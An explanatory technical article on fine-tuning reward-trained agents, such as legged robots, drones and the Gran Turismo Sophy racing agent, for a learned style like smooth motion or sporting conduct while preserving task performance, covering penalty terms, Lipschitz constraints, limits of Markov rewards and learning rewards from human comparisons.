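# Adding a learned style to a reward-trained agent without losing its task performance

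## The problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a formula turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its later actions get higher rewards. This works well when programmers can write the reward in code, for instance as a robot's speed or a game score. But people usually also care how the agent does the job, such as whether a robot moves smoothly or a written answer is readable. These qualities are hard to put in code, so researchers often learn them from human judgements or demonstrations and then train the finished agent further to display them. This further training can damage the agent's existing task performance.

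### A robot dog trained on speed alone

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a simulated A1, a four-legged robot, to move at whatever speed and turning rate a user commands. In one version of the experiment, the reward depended only on how closely the robot matched the command. At a command of 1.2 metres per second, the robot averaged 1.22, but it did so by vibrating its legs at high speed and hammering its feet on the ground, which worked because the simulator's physics was inaccurate. The gait was also inefficient. Its cost of transport, which is the power used divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed, ranged from 5.2 to 14.0 across four commanded speeds, while controllers trained with an added reward for natural movement stayed close to 1. Escontrela and colleagues judged the vibrating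 gait too violent to try on the real robot.

Simple rewards have often produced competent movement. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained several simulated bodies on varied terrain with a reward based on forward progress, and the bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn. Escontrela and colleagues cite that work when they say that controllers trained this way often move jerkily even while maximising the reward.

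The robot dog's controller is a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. This policy is a small neural network that takes in the robot's joint angles, joint speeds, orientation and previous actions, and sets new target angles for the joints thirty times a second. The task reward, sometimes called the programmatic reward, is computed by a program and measures how well the agent does its job, which here means how closely the robot's motion matches the commanded motion. The task return is the total task reward over an episode (one run from start to finish), averaged over many episodes. A reward-optimal policy has the highest possible task return, and the vibrating gait's return may well be close to that.

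The task reward left out the style component, which is the part of what people want that concerns how the agent does the task. For the robot dog, it is a gait without the vibration and hammering. A style reward is a numerical signal for this component, either written by hand or learned from people. Roboticists still use the term in that sense. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) adds hand-written penalties on abrupt actions and fast joint movements, and describes them as style rewards that "do not define the task itself" but are required for a safe and smooth transfer from simulation to the real robot. In robotics, style can determine whether people are willing to turn the robot on.

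A person who cannot write a formula for a natural gait can still watch two short clips of the robot and pick the better one. Each judgement is called a comparison, or preference label. A reward model is a network trained to predict comparisons, and its output can serve as a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to simulated robots and Atari games. Escontrela and colleagues instead used demonstrations, which consisted of 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd. They trained a network to distinguish the dog's movements from the robot's, and the robot earned style reward for movements that the network classified as the dog's.

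Fine-tuning means training an existing policy further, on a changed reward or new data, instead of starting from random settings. The baseline is the policy before it is fine-tuned for style. Escontrela and colleagues trained on the task and style rewards together from the start, with a fixed weight on each, rather than fine-tuning. If they had kept the vibrating controller and trained it further with the style reward, that controller would have been the baseline.

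### The formal problem

Write π for a policy, and r_task(s, a, s′) for the task reward that the agent earns when it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The task return is then

$$J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_{\text{task}}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where the expectation averages over episodes and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. (With γ = 1 this is the plain average total.) The style return J_style has the same form, with the style reward r_style in place of the task reward.

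A program computes r_task, but nobody has a formula for r_style, although people can recognise more or less of it when they see it. The engineers already hold a baseline policy π₀, trained on r_task until it stopped improving. They want a policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{style}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) \geq \tau$$

The number τ is the task threshold, the lowest task return that they will accept.

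Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, use this form and set the threshold at a fraction α of the best achievable task value. In their example, a robot arm has to reach a target, and the demonstrations reach it along a wavy path. At α = 1.0, the arm ignored the demonstrations and took the efficient route. At 0.9, it kept most of its task performance and partly followed the wavy path, and at 0.8 it followed the path fully while still meeting the threshold. A threshold stated as a fraction only makes sense where returns are positive. If the best possible return is −100, 90% of it is −90, which no policy can reach.

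Other researchers write the problem as a weighted sum. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) start with a policy trained on a basic reward r and look for one that does well on ωr + r_R, where r_R is an add-on reward and ω is a weight. They call this policy customization. The weighted sum is closely related to the threshold form, but someone has to choose a weight instead of a threshold. Training on a weighted sum gives up task return wherever the gain in style is worth more at the chosen weight, and nobody knows beforehand how far the task return will fall. The weight also has no natural unit. In *Acting with Style*, Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) ask what it could mean for the style reward to be two times the task reward. A threshold, by contrast, can be a lap time or a success rate, which people know how to judge.

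Wang and colleagues take the add-on reward as given. *MEReQ* (2024) starts from the same set-up but treats the add-on reward as an unknown human preference and infers it from people's interventions. This is closer to the usual situation with style, but it adds a difficulty that the formulas above don't show. The formulas maximise the style people actually want, while training can only use an estimate of it, so a policy can score well on the estimate and still be a poor match for the style people want.

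### Why start from a trained agent

Training on both rewards from the beginning, as Escontrela and colleagues did, avoids the risk of forgetting, but every change to the style requires a new training run. Aytemiz and colleagues, writing about video games, point out that even a small change to an agent ordinarily means restarting the whole process, and that rebalancing the rewards can take up to weeks of distributed training. Wang and colleagues also object to retraining a policy for each new requirement. Adjusting an already trained agent takes less computation per attempt, which allows more attempts before a deadline.

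How much this saving matters depends on the agent. The robot dog needed 4 billion simulation steps, about 4.2 years of simulated experience, but a single graphics processor ran them in 16 hours. Retraining on that scale is inconvenient but feasible. It would be a greater burden for a large game agent or a language model. Aytemiz and colleagues argue for the saving using a simplified two-dimensional navigation task and don't measure it, though it is hard to doubt that there is one.

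Their other reason is that the engineers who build a game studio's agents and the designers who decide how those agents should behave are often separate groups, and it is unrealistic to expect designers to learn enough reinforcement learning to edit a reward function. If training happens in two stages, the engineer can get the task right first, and the designer can then judge the style by choosing between clips, which takes no programming. The same division suits a robot whose buyer has preferences about how it behaves. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) adapted a four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person so that it walked on that person's right. The paper defines style adaptation as adjusting a pre-trained robot to people's preferences while keeping its ability to perform the original task.

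Anyone who receives a finished policy without its training set-up has to add the style without knowing the reward on which the agent trained. Wang and colleagues customised Gran Turismo Sophy, a champion-level racing agent, with a method that needs the agent's action probabilities and a model of how the car responds, but not the original reward.

Two-stage training has its own risk, which is that the policy can over-fit the new reward and forget its original task. *FDPP* (2025) warns of this when robot policies are fine-tuned on a human-preference reward alone.

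### Necessary cost and avoidable loss

With the learned style reward, the robot dog's cost of transport fell to about 1, but its speed control got slightly worse. At a command of 1.2 metres per second it averaged 1.11, where the vibrating version had averaged 1.22. Few people would object to that trade, but its cause is unclear. Perhaps no dog-like gait on this machine can hold a speed as exactly as vibrating legs can, or perhaps such a gait exists and the training, with fixed weights of 0.65 on style and 0.35 on the task, did not find it. A third controller in the same experiment, trained with a hand-written style reward, averaged 0.41 at a command of 0.4, with a cost of transport of 1.54. So fairly calm legs are compatible with accurate speed, at least at a slow walk, but this result doesn't establish whether a dog-like gait is.

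The necessary loss from a style is the task return that even the best policy with the desired degree of that style must lose. Avoidable loss is any further loss of task return, caused by faults in the learned reward or in the training. People can reduce the necessary loss only by changing what they ask for, either accepting less of the style or a lower threshold. Avoidable loss can be reduced with better comparisons or a better training method, so an engineer who mistakes it for necessary loss will settle for a worse agent than the task and the style allow.

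Wang and colleagues observe that some loss may be necessary, because even the optimal policy may trade away basic performance when the add-on task contradicts the basic one. They therefore report basic and add-on rewards separately as well as in total. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) does the same and includes a comparison that bears on avoidable loss. A policy fine-tuned on the add-on reward alone struggled to keep its basic performance. Its total reward was lower than that of a method that also took account of the original policy, so it had given up more basic performance than its add-on gains were worth.

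A simulated robot that closes a drawer is a cleaner example. Marta and colleagues wanted it to close the drawer from the right-hand side, a style compatible with the task. When they fine-tuned the whole reward model on a few hundred comparisons, the model gave high reward only in a narrow region of behaviour, and a robot trained on it might push the table from the right and leave the drawer open. With 400 comparisons, this method reached an average return of 3,412 on the original task and −10.65 on style. Their own method freezes the original reward model and learns a small correction to it, and it reached 4,622 and −3.87. Since the second result is better on both counts, at least part of the first method's loss on the task was avoidable. The results with 200 comparisons don't show whether the loss was avoidable, because fine-tuning the whole model lost more of the task but gained more of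 the style. The original reward model was itself learned, whereas a task reward in the strict sense is coded, and results varied a good deal between training runs.

Style and task performance do not always conflict. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) started with policies trained for style on recorded behaviour, then added the task reward. Task scores rose and the style held in nearly all the environments, so the style-only policies had room to improve at the task without losing style. Further task gains weakened the style only when training prioritised the task over style.

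Research on language models makes a similar division in the alignment tax, which is the ability a model loses when developers train it on human preferences or for safety. Young (2026) derives a formula that splits this tax into an irreducible part, fixed by the structure of the data, and a residual that shrinks towards zero as the model gets larger. These parts only partly match necessary and avoidable loss, because a developer with a model of fixed size cannot train the residual away. Measured taxes also differ widely between tasks, which an average would hide. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the same preference training lowered the score on one task by only 0.55 points and on another by 30.16 points.

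### "Reward-optimal" usually means "best found"

Outside small textbook problems, nobody can compute the highest possible task return, so in practice a "reward-optimal policy" is the best one that training on the task reward has produced. Wen and colleagues first train on the task reward alone until progress stops and use the resulting average return as their estimate of the optimum. They raise the estimate whenever later training, with the style reward included, does better. The estimate matters because their constraint depends on it. If it is too high, no policy can satisfy the constraint, and if it is too low, a mediocre policy could satisfy it.

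Later training can improve task performance because a second source of reward sometimes helps an agent learn the task. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with a reward learned from comparisons between clips, made by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, these robots scored slightly higher on the true reward than robots trained on it directly. The team tentatively suggested that the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom passes another car. Human judges favoured any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their comparisons outscored A3C, a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. DQN, another algorithm trained on that score, matched the agent trained on human comparisons, so A3C had stopped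 well short of what was possible. These results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, because the agents learned from scratch and the Enduro result with human judges comes from a single run, but they do show that a policy trained on the task reward alone can leave room for improvement on that reward.

Comparing a styled policy only with the baseline can understate how much task performance was lost. Suppose the best possible task return is 100, the baseline reaches 90, and the best policy with the wanted style would reach 97. The style then requires a loss of at least 3. A fine-tuned policy that has the style and scores 90 matches the baseline, but it scores 7 less than the best policy with that style.

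## Trying to write the style as a reward

Faults in a learned reward can cause avoidable losses in task performance. An engineer who can write the style as a formula avoids these faults and doesn't have to collect human judgements. Some styles are easy to write this way. For example, the developers of the language model DeepSeek-R1 rewarded it for keeping its reasoning in one language. Smoothness is harder, and each of the many formulas roboticists have tried leaves out part of what people mean by smooth movement.

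### Penalties on jerky movement

Agents can learn jerky control even on trivial tasks. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built a one-dimensional problem in which the agent sees its distance from a goal and should simply move by that distance. The trained agents instead learned near on-off control, pushing hard one way or the other, and their actions oscillated as they tried to stay on the goal. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, attribute jerky control in simulated robots partly to simulators, which tend to assume that a motor can deliver any torque at any moment. Nothing in training then discourages violent switching that a real motor could not perform.

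The usual remedy is to subtract penalties from the task reward. Let a_t be the list of commands at step t (usually target angles for the joints), q_t the joint angles, τ_i the torque at joint i, and Δt the time between steps. The notation ‖x‖² means the sum of the squared entries of x. Common penalties, and the corresponding one for jerk, are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{change of action:}\quad & \lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2\\
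\text{second difference:}\quad & \lVert a_t-2a_{t-1}+a_{t-2}\rVert^2\\
\text{jerk:}\quad & \lVert (q_t-3q_{t-1}+3q_{t-2}-q_{t-3})/\Delta t^3\rVert^2\\
\text{torque:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i \tau_i^2\\
\text{power:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i (\tau_i\,\dot q_i)^2
\end{aligned}$$

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, or the third derivative of position. Chen and colleagues use third derivatives to measure jitter after training, not as a penalty. In *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024), the torque penalty protects the motors and saves energy, penalties on joint speed and acceleration prevent vibration, and the first and second differences smooth the path of each joint. The squared power term comes from *DTC* (2023), where it discourages arbitrary leg movements, especially while a foot is in the air.

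Every penalty needs a weight, which engineers find by trial and error, often again for each new robot. *Shape Your Body* (2026) has 19 penalty terms, with a weight of 3.0 on the change of action and 0.1 on the second difference. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the change of action has a weight of 0.1 and joint acceleration a weight of 0.00000025. Much of that gap comes from the units, since squared accelerations are very large numbers, so it is hard to tell from the weights which term matters more.

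Each penalty also misses some unwanted behaviour. The change-of-action penalty is zero for any constant command, including one that presses a joint against its stop. It also favours slow changes. Moving a command from 0 to 1 in a single step gives a penalty of 1, while ten steps of 0.1 give a total of only 0.1. This is good for walking but bad for a robot that has to catch itself after a stumble. The second-difference penalty is zero for a command that rises at a steady rate, and the jerk penalty is zero for constant acceleration. The power penalty is zero when a robot holds a posture that requires high torque, because no joint is moving, so engineers often add the torque penalty to cover that case.

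Small details of the formula can also change what the reward encourages. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) penalizes power by summing torque times joint velocity without squaring the products. When a joint brakes, its torque opposes its motion, so the product is negative and the penalty becomes a small bonus.

A robot that stands still avoids nearly all of these penalties. This happened during training in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where the agent could learn to ignore the reward for following the commanded speed. The paper changes the reward to r_vel − k·r_pen, where r_vel rewards the commanded speed, r_pen adds up the penalties, and k rises slowly from 0 to 1 during training. The robot first learns to walk in any manner and then to walk well. By the end of training, k equals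 1 and the penalties apply in full. The gradual start can therefore keep the robot from settling into standing still early in training, but it cannot help if the penalties for walking exceed the reward for it, because standing still is then the better policy under the full reward.

Another fix is to penalize idleness. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), the robot receives its main reward at the end of an episode for reaching a target, but it incurs penalties throughout, and these are larger while it walks. The paper adds a small penalty for waiting far from the target. A high enough task threshold would also rule out standing still.

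### Building smoothness into the policy

Mysore and colleagues argue that smoothness depends only on the policy's actions, so training can act on the policy directly and leave the reward alone. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), maximises

$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert, \qquad \bar s_t \sim \mathcal N(s_t,\sigma)$$

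where J is the usual training objective and π(s) is the action that the policy chooses in state s. The first penalty compares the actions in two successive states. The second compares the action in the actual state with the action in an imaginary nearby state, which the method makes by adding random noise about the size of the expected measurement error. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of each.

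CAPS was tested on four simulated tasks with four training algorithms, with 11 agents trained for each combination. The smoothness score averages the frequencies in the control signal, weighted by amplitude, so a lower score means smoother control. CAPS lowered the score in all 16 combinations, while the average task reward fell in nine and rose in seven. For agents trained with the DDPG algorithm on a pendulum task, CAPS improved the smoothness score from 47.6 to 7.1, but the reward fell from −146 to −188. On Ant, a task with a four-legged body, the average reward rose with all four algorithms, although it varied so much between runs that some of the increase may be due to chance.

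In a more demanding test, a real drone had to turn at the rates a pilot commanded. Mysore and colleagues compared CAPS with the best agent from Neuroflight, an earlier project that had used an elaborate hand-written reward to get smooth control. In flight, the average current fell from 22.87 amps with Neuroflight to 4.86 with CAPS, and the smoothness score fell from 4.3 to 0.16. The tracking error rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for flying. CAPS may not explain the whole difference, because its results are an average of ten agents while Neuroflight's come from one selected agent, and the CAPS agents also had a simpler reward.

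That loss of accuracy seems unnecessary. A conventional controller, tuned by a standard procedure, flew the same drone with an error of 5.01, a current of 8.07 amps and a smoothness score of 0.4. So the drone can track as well as it did with Neuroflight while flying about ten times more smoothly. Only someone who needs even smoother control has a reason to accept the larger error. The second penalty alone produced smoother control than the first alone (a score of 0.37 compared with 1.10) but a larger error (14.85 compared with 7.82).

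Smoothing the policy's output with a filter would be simpler than changing the policy, but one of the filters Mysore and colleagues tried on their one-dimensional problem caused a total loss of control. A policy learns how the system responds to its commands, and a filter added afterwards changes that response.

Chen and colleagues start from a mathematical definition of smoothness. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some constant K satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so that a small change in the input can never cause a large change in the output. They first ask for the best policy whose gradient ∇_s log π(a|s) never exceeds K in size. This gradient measures how sharply the log-probability of an action changes with the state. Finding its maximum over all states is intractable, so they take the average over the states and actions that the robot encounters, and then turn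 the limit into a penalty with a fixed weight:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_s \log \pi(a\mid s)\rVert^2\right]$$

The practical advantage is that training can compute exactly how each network parameter affects this penalty, whereas it has to estimate the effect on a reward by trial and error. However, some of the original guarantee is lost, because an average can be small while the policy still reacts very strongly in a few rare states.

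They tested the method on a simulated humanoid told to walk at various speeds. The task return below measures only how well the robot followed the commanded speed and turning rate, and each figure averages three training runs.

| Training method | Action jitter | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 24.98 |
| Written smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 26.56 |
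| Lipschitz penalty, λ = 0.001 | 3.69 | 26.32 |
| Lipschitz penalty, λ = 0.002 | 3.21 | 26.03 |
| Lipschitz penalty, λ = 0.005 | 2.10 | 23.92 |
| Lipschitz penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.17 | 16.11 |

Written rewards and the Lipschitz penalty at 0.002 both removed most of the jitter but reduced the task return by 8 to 10%, and the difference in return between them is well within the variation between runs. With the penalty at 0.01, the robot lost 44% of its return and its joints moved at about a fifth of their unsmoothed speed. A policy that ignores its inputs has a gradient of zero, so the penalty also favours policies that hardly respond to them.

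The penalty has loopholes as well. The humanoid's policy receives both current and past observations. When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty only to the current observation, jitter was 7.16 instead of 3.21, because the policy could still react sharply to changes in the history. Randomness could be another loophole. If a policy adds random noise of fixed spread σ to an average action μ(s), the expected penalty in state s is ‖∇μ(s)‖²/σ², so training can lower it by making the actions noisier without making the average action less sensitive.

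Engineers still use this penalty, but not always alone. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work typically applied the same bound in every direction, although a robot may need to respond strongly to a push and hardly at all to sensor noise. *DAMP* (2026) combines the penalty with adversarial motion priors, the method Escontrela and colleagues used to train their robot to move like a dog. The combination makes sense because the written penalty only discourages abrupt actions, and a robot can limp or shuffle very smoothly. It learns the rest of the gait from recorded motion.

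### Gait and posture as written limits

Gait and posture turn out to be easier to write than "natural movement", because engineers can describe them with quantities that a simulator already measures. Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, gave each such quantity a permitted range. Let z be the distance inside a limit, so that z is negative once the robot has crossed it. The reward for that limit is

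$$B(z;\delta)=\begin{cases}\log z, & z>\delta\\[4pt] \log\delta-\tfrac12\left[\left(\dfrac{z-2\delta}{\delta}\right)^2-1\right], & z\le\delta\end{cases}$$

An ordinary logarithm has no value at or beyond the limit, where z is zero or negative. The second line replaces it with a curve that gets steeper the further the robot goes past the limit, so training always has a direction in which to correct the robot. A smaller δ makes this curve steeper.

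In the main four-legged mode, for instance, the body should stay between 0.52 and 0.66 metres above the ground, with δ = 0.04 and a weight of 0.1. A body 3 centimetres below the middle of this range gets about 0.02 less reward per step than one at the middle. The loss grows to about 0.24 at 2 centimetres below the lower limit, and to about 1.1 at 12 centimetres below it. The robot can therefore adjust its posture to the ground with little loss of reward, but loses much more if it crawls.

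The gait limit works in a similar way. A sine wave for each foot sets the rhythm, and the robot has to keep the foot down near the peak of the wave and lift it near the trough. In between, the foot can be up or down. With the usual setting, a foot can spend 30 to 70% of each cycle on the ground without a severe penalty. Another limit requires a lifted foot to clear the surrounding ground by at least 7 centimetres.

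With these rewards, a 45-kilogram four-legged robot called HOUND galloped at 4.67 metres per second and climbed a 58-centimetre step in all five attempts. With other settings, it walked on three legs or two. Kim and colleagues also trained a baseline without the barrier terms or a predefined gait. On high steps, the baseline's foot clearance became unstable, and it eventually stopped moving. Here the style helped with the task, since a robot that lifts its feet higher is less likely to catch them on a step. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the barrier rewards also include a term for following the commanded speed.

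Doubling or halving δ did not noticeably change how well the robot followed its speed commands, which suggests that the method needs less tuning than ordinary penalties. But the engineers still had to choose the ranges and adjust them for each task. For high steps, they widened the limits on body height so that the robot could pitch steeply. Kim and colleagues describe the result as natural, animal-like motion, but they report no ratings from viewers.

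### Sporting conduct in a racing game

Gran Turismo Sophy, the racing agent that Wang and colleagues later customised, had to race under vague rules. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, wanted it to beat the best human players without driving unfairly. Racing rules allow some accidental contact, and human judges called stewards decide who deserves a penalty based on context, such as what the contact did to the other car. The game signals to the agent that a collision has happened but not whether anyone was to blame.

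The team first tried adding penalties to the reward based on an analysis of who was to blame for each collision. As they made this analysis more accurate, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. The paper doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that an agent isn't penalized for collisions blamed on someone else, so it has little reason to avoid them.

For the final races, the Sophy team penalised every collision, regardless of fault. A second penalty applied when Sophy hit a car in front of it, and grew with the square of the difference in velocity. On the very fast Sarthe track, raising the general penalty made Sophy timid, so the team instead added a penalty for collisions that were probably unsporting. It applied when Sophy hit an opponent from behind or from the side on a straight, or was in any collision on a bend unless an opponent had run into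 the back of it. When the team experimented with removing parts of the collision penalties, test drivers and stewards found the agents much too unsportsmanlike.

The agent's conduct also depended on its opponents in training. An agent that trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. With the final reward in place, the team still had to choose which policy to race. They saved policies at intervals, discarded the weaker ones based on lap times and collision counts, and had a human committee study scores, plots and videos of the rest. Test drivers then raced against the finalists and commented on them. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team tried many versions of the reward before the test drivers accepted one. The agent switched to a more competitive policy after the first 2,100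 metres.

Sophy won the team event in October 2021 by 104 points to 52, after losing an earlier one in July. In the Sarthe race it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The written reward was therefore good enough to race with, but only because people repeatedly judged and chose among the behaviours it produced.

### A preference that no reward per step can represent

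Sporting conduct was hard to write as a reward because nobody knew the formula, and the same is true of the backflip that Christiano and colleagues trained from human comparisons. People often confuse this with the much stronger claim that no formula could exist. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved the stronger claim for certain preferences and one type of formula, the Markov reward, which is a number that depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier.

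A small example shows how this can happen. An agent alternates between two states whatever it does, so it visits them equally often, and in each state it goes left or right. Someone wants it to make the same choice in both states and doesn't mind which. A text that should stick to either British or American spelling is a similar case. Write r₁(L) for the reward for going left in state 1, r₂(R) for going right in state 2, and so on. Always going left has to beat going left and then right, and always going right has to beat going right and then left:

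$$\begin{aligned} r_1(L)+r_2(L) &> r_1(L)+r_2(R)\\ r_1(R)+r_2(R) &> r_1(R)+r_2(L)\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two inequalities gives r₁(L) + r₂(L) + r₁(R) + r₂(R) on both sides. This sum can't be greater than itself, so no choice of rewards satisfies both inequalities. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies each state's rewards by a fixed factor.

Abel and colleagues discuss a related case, in which three of the four policies are acceptable and only the one that takes the second action in both states is bad. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the bad one equally good too. But if the acceptable policies may differ in value, a reward that gives a higher value to the first action in each state puts all three above the bad one. Allowing different values doesn't help with the same-choice preference, because the inequalities above never required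 the two acceptable policies to be equal.

The practical damage is often small. An engineer can easily write a reward that favours always going left, and an agent trained on it will behave acceptably. But the engineer has to pick a side in advance, and may pick the one that is worse for the task.

Learning the reward from people doesn't remove the limit, because the contradiction doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. Suppose a reward model scores each step separately and adds up the scores, and people always prefer the clips with matching choices. Given equal numbers of each comparison, the standard fitting method gives all four kinds of clip the same score. The model then predicts preferences no better than chance, however many comparisons it receives, even though people agree perfectly. An engineer who sees this pattern should suspect the form of the model before buying more labels.

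Adding memory to the state solves the problem. For example, if the state includes the previous action, the designer can reward the agent for repeating it. The change-of-action penalty already works this way, since it depends on both the last action and the current one, and Chen and colleagues include the last action among the policy's inputs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes clear that Abel and colleagues' result concerns rewards that use the same states as the environment, so it does not apply once the designer adds information to those states. The paper also gives an example of two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. No reward can separate them, but this hardly matters for style because nobody will ever see the difference.

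A reward model can also score a whole segment, giving a high score to left-left and right-right and a low score to the others. The segment has to be long enough to contain both choices, and the agent gets less information about which action earned the score. A third option is to keep several rewards separate instead of adding them up. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state), some set of separate per-step rewards can pick it out.

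### Testing a written term before learning one

Wurman and colleagues combined written measures with human judgement to choose between finished policies. An engineer can use the same combination earlier, to decide whether a style needs a learned reward at all:

1. Write the term and record clips from several policies, most of them with similar task returns so that people judge the style and not the success. Include some clips in which the agent does very little, because written penalties tend to favour them.
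2. Rank the clips by the term.
3. Have several people compare pairs of clips without seeing the scores. Count how often the term agrees with them, and how often they agree with one another.
4. If the term agrees with people about as often as they agree among themselves, use it. If it doesn't, look at the pairs where it fails. A fault that someone can describe, such as dragging feet, may need only another limit of the kind that Kim and colleagues used. Learn the style if the disagreements remain and nobody can say what causes them.

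If people rarely agree with one another, they first have to settle what they want, since a learned reward would only average their preferences. A reward term that passes the first test needs a second one after training, using clips from the new policy. Training favours whatever scores well, so it can produce behaviour that none of the original clips contained. Sophy's blame-based penalties became more accurate in theory, but only races against the trained agents showed how aggressively they drove.

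## Learning the style from comparisons

When a written reward term repeatedly fails to match people's choices and nobody can explain why, an engineer can learn the style from those choices instead. The engineer records short clips of the trained agent, pairs them, asks people which clip in each pair shows more of the style, and fits a reward model to the answers. This model then provides the style reward for fine-tuning.

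### Fitting a reward to the answers

Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The reward model r̂ gives each step of a clip a number, and the clip's score S is the sum of these numbers. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_A-S_B)}},\qquad S_A=\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A,a_t^A)$$

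Equal scores predict that people will choose each clip half the time. A difference of 1 predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time, a difference of 2 predicts 88%, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

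$$L=-\sum_{(A,B,y)}\Big[\,y\log P(A\succ B)+(1-y)\log P(B\succ A)\Big]$$

Here y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and ½ for a tie. If A scores 2 more than B, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss when the person chose A and 2.13 when they chose B. Careless answers on easy pairs therefore have a large effect on the fit. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05, so the predicted probability of either choice never exceeds 95%. They also averaged the outputs of several networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers, and left out pairs that the person could not compare.

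### The backflip

Researchers had learned from comparisons before 2017, but mostly on small problems or with hand-written features. Christiano and colleagues made the method work with neural networks on much harder problems. In one experiment, they taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. After 900 comparisons between video clips, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. The paper says it is unclear how to write a reward for this by hand and reports no results for one, so we can't tell how well a hand-written reward would have worked. The researchers also judged the clips themselves, and they presumably knew what they were looking for.

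They trained two other unusual behaviours in the same way. A simulated two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent playing Enduro, where the usual aim is to overtake other cars, learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with them for much of the time.

All three agents learned from scratch and without a task reward. Useful clips are harder to collect from an agent that is already trained, because it tends to repeat one solution. If every clip shows the same hammering gait, the raters have no differences to compare. An engineer can get more variety by using earlier saved versions of the policy, adding noise to the actions, or using versions trained with different hand-written penalties.

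Even a varied first batch goes out of date once fine-tuning leads the policy to behaviour that the batch doesn't contain. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. They concluded that people should keep comparing clips while the agent trains. This also gives some protection against over-optimisation, where the reward model's score rises while real quality falls.

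### Designing the comparisons

The clips in these experiments lasted between one and two seconds. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. Raters spent much of their time with very short clips working out what was happening, but for longer clips, rating time grew roughly in proportion to length. The team tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. Reaching the same result with single frames took many more comparisons.

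To judge a style, raters also need a clip long enough to show it. Half a second may be enough to see a tremor, but a limp only shows over a full stride. Video at 30 frames per second cannot properly show a vibration faster than 15 cycles per second, so raters may need footage recorded at a higher rate and played in slow motion. Some qualities, such as torque, are not visible at all, which is why Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their robot tasks. If motor load matters, the engineer should keep a written penalty for it.

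The two clips in a pair should have similar task results. If one robot gets much further than the other, a rater may prefer it however badly it moves, and the reward model then learns to score task success instead of style. Fine-tuning on that model together with the task reward would reward success twice. The clips should also match in commanded speed, terrain and starting position. Christiano and colleagues generally compared clips that began in different states, which made the raters' answers harder to interpret, but a simulator usually lets an engineer start both clips from the same state.

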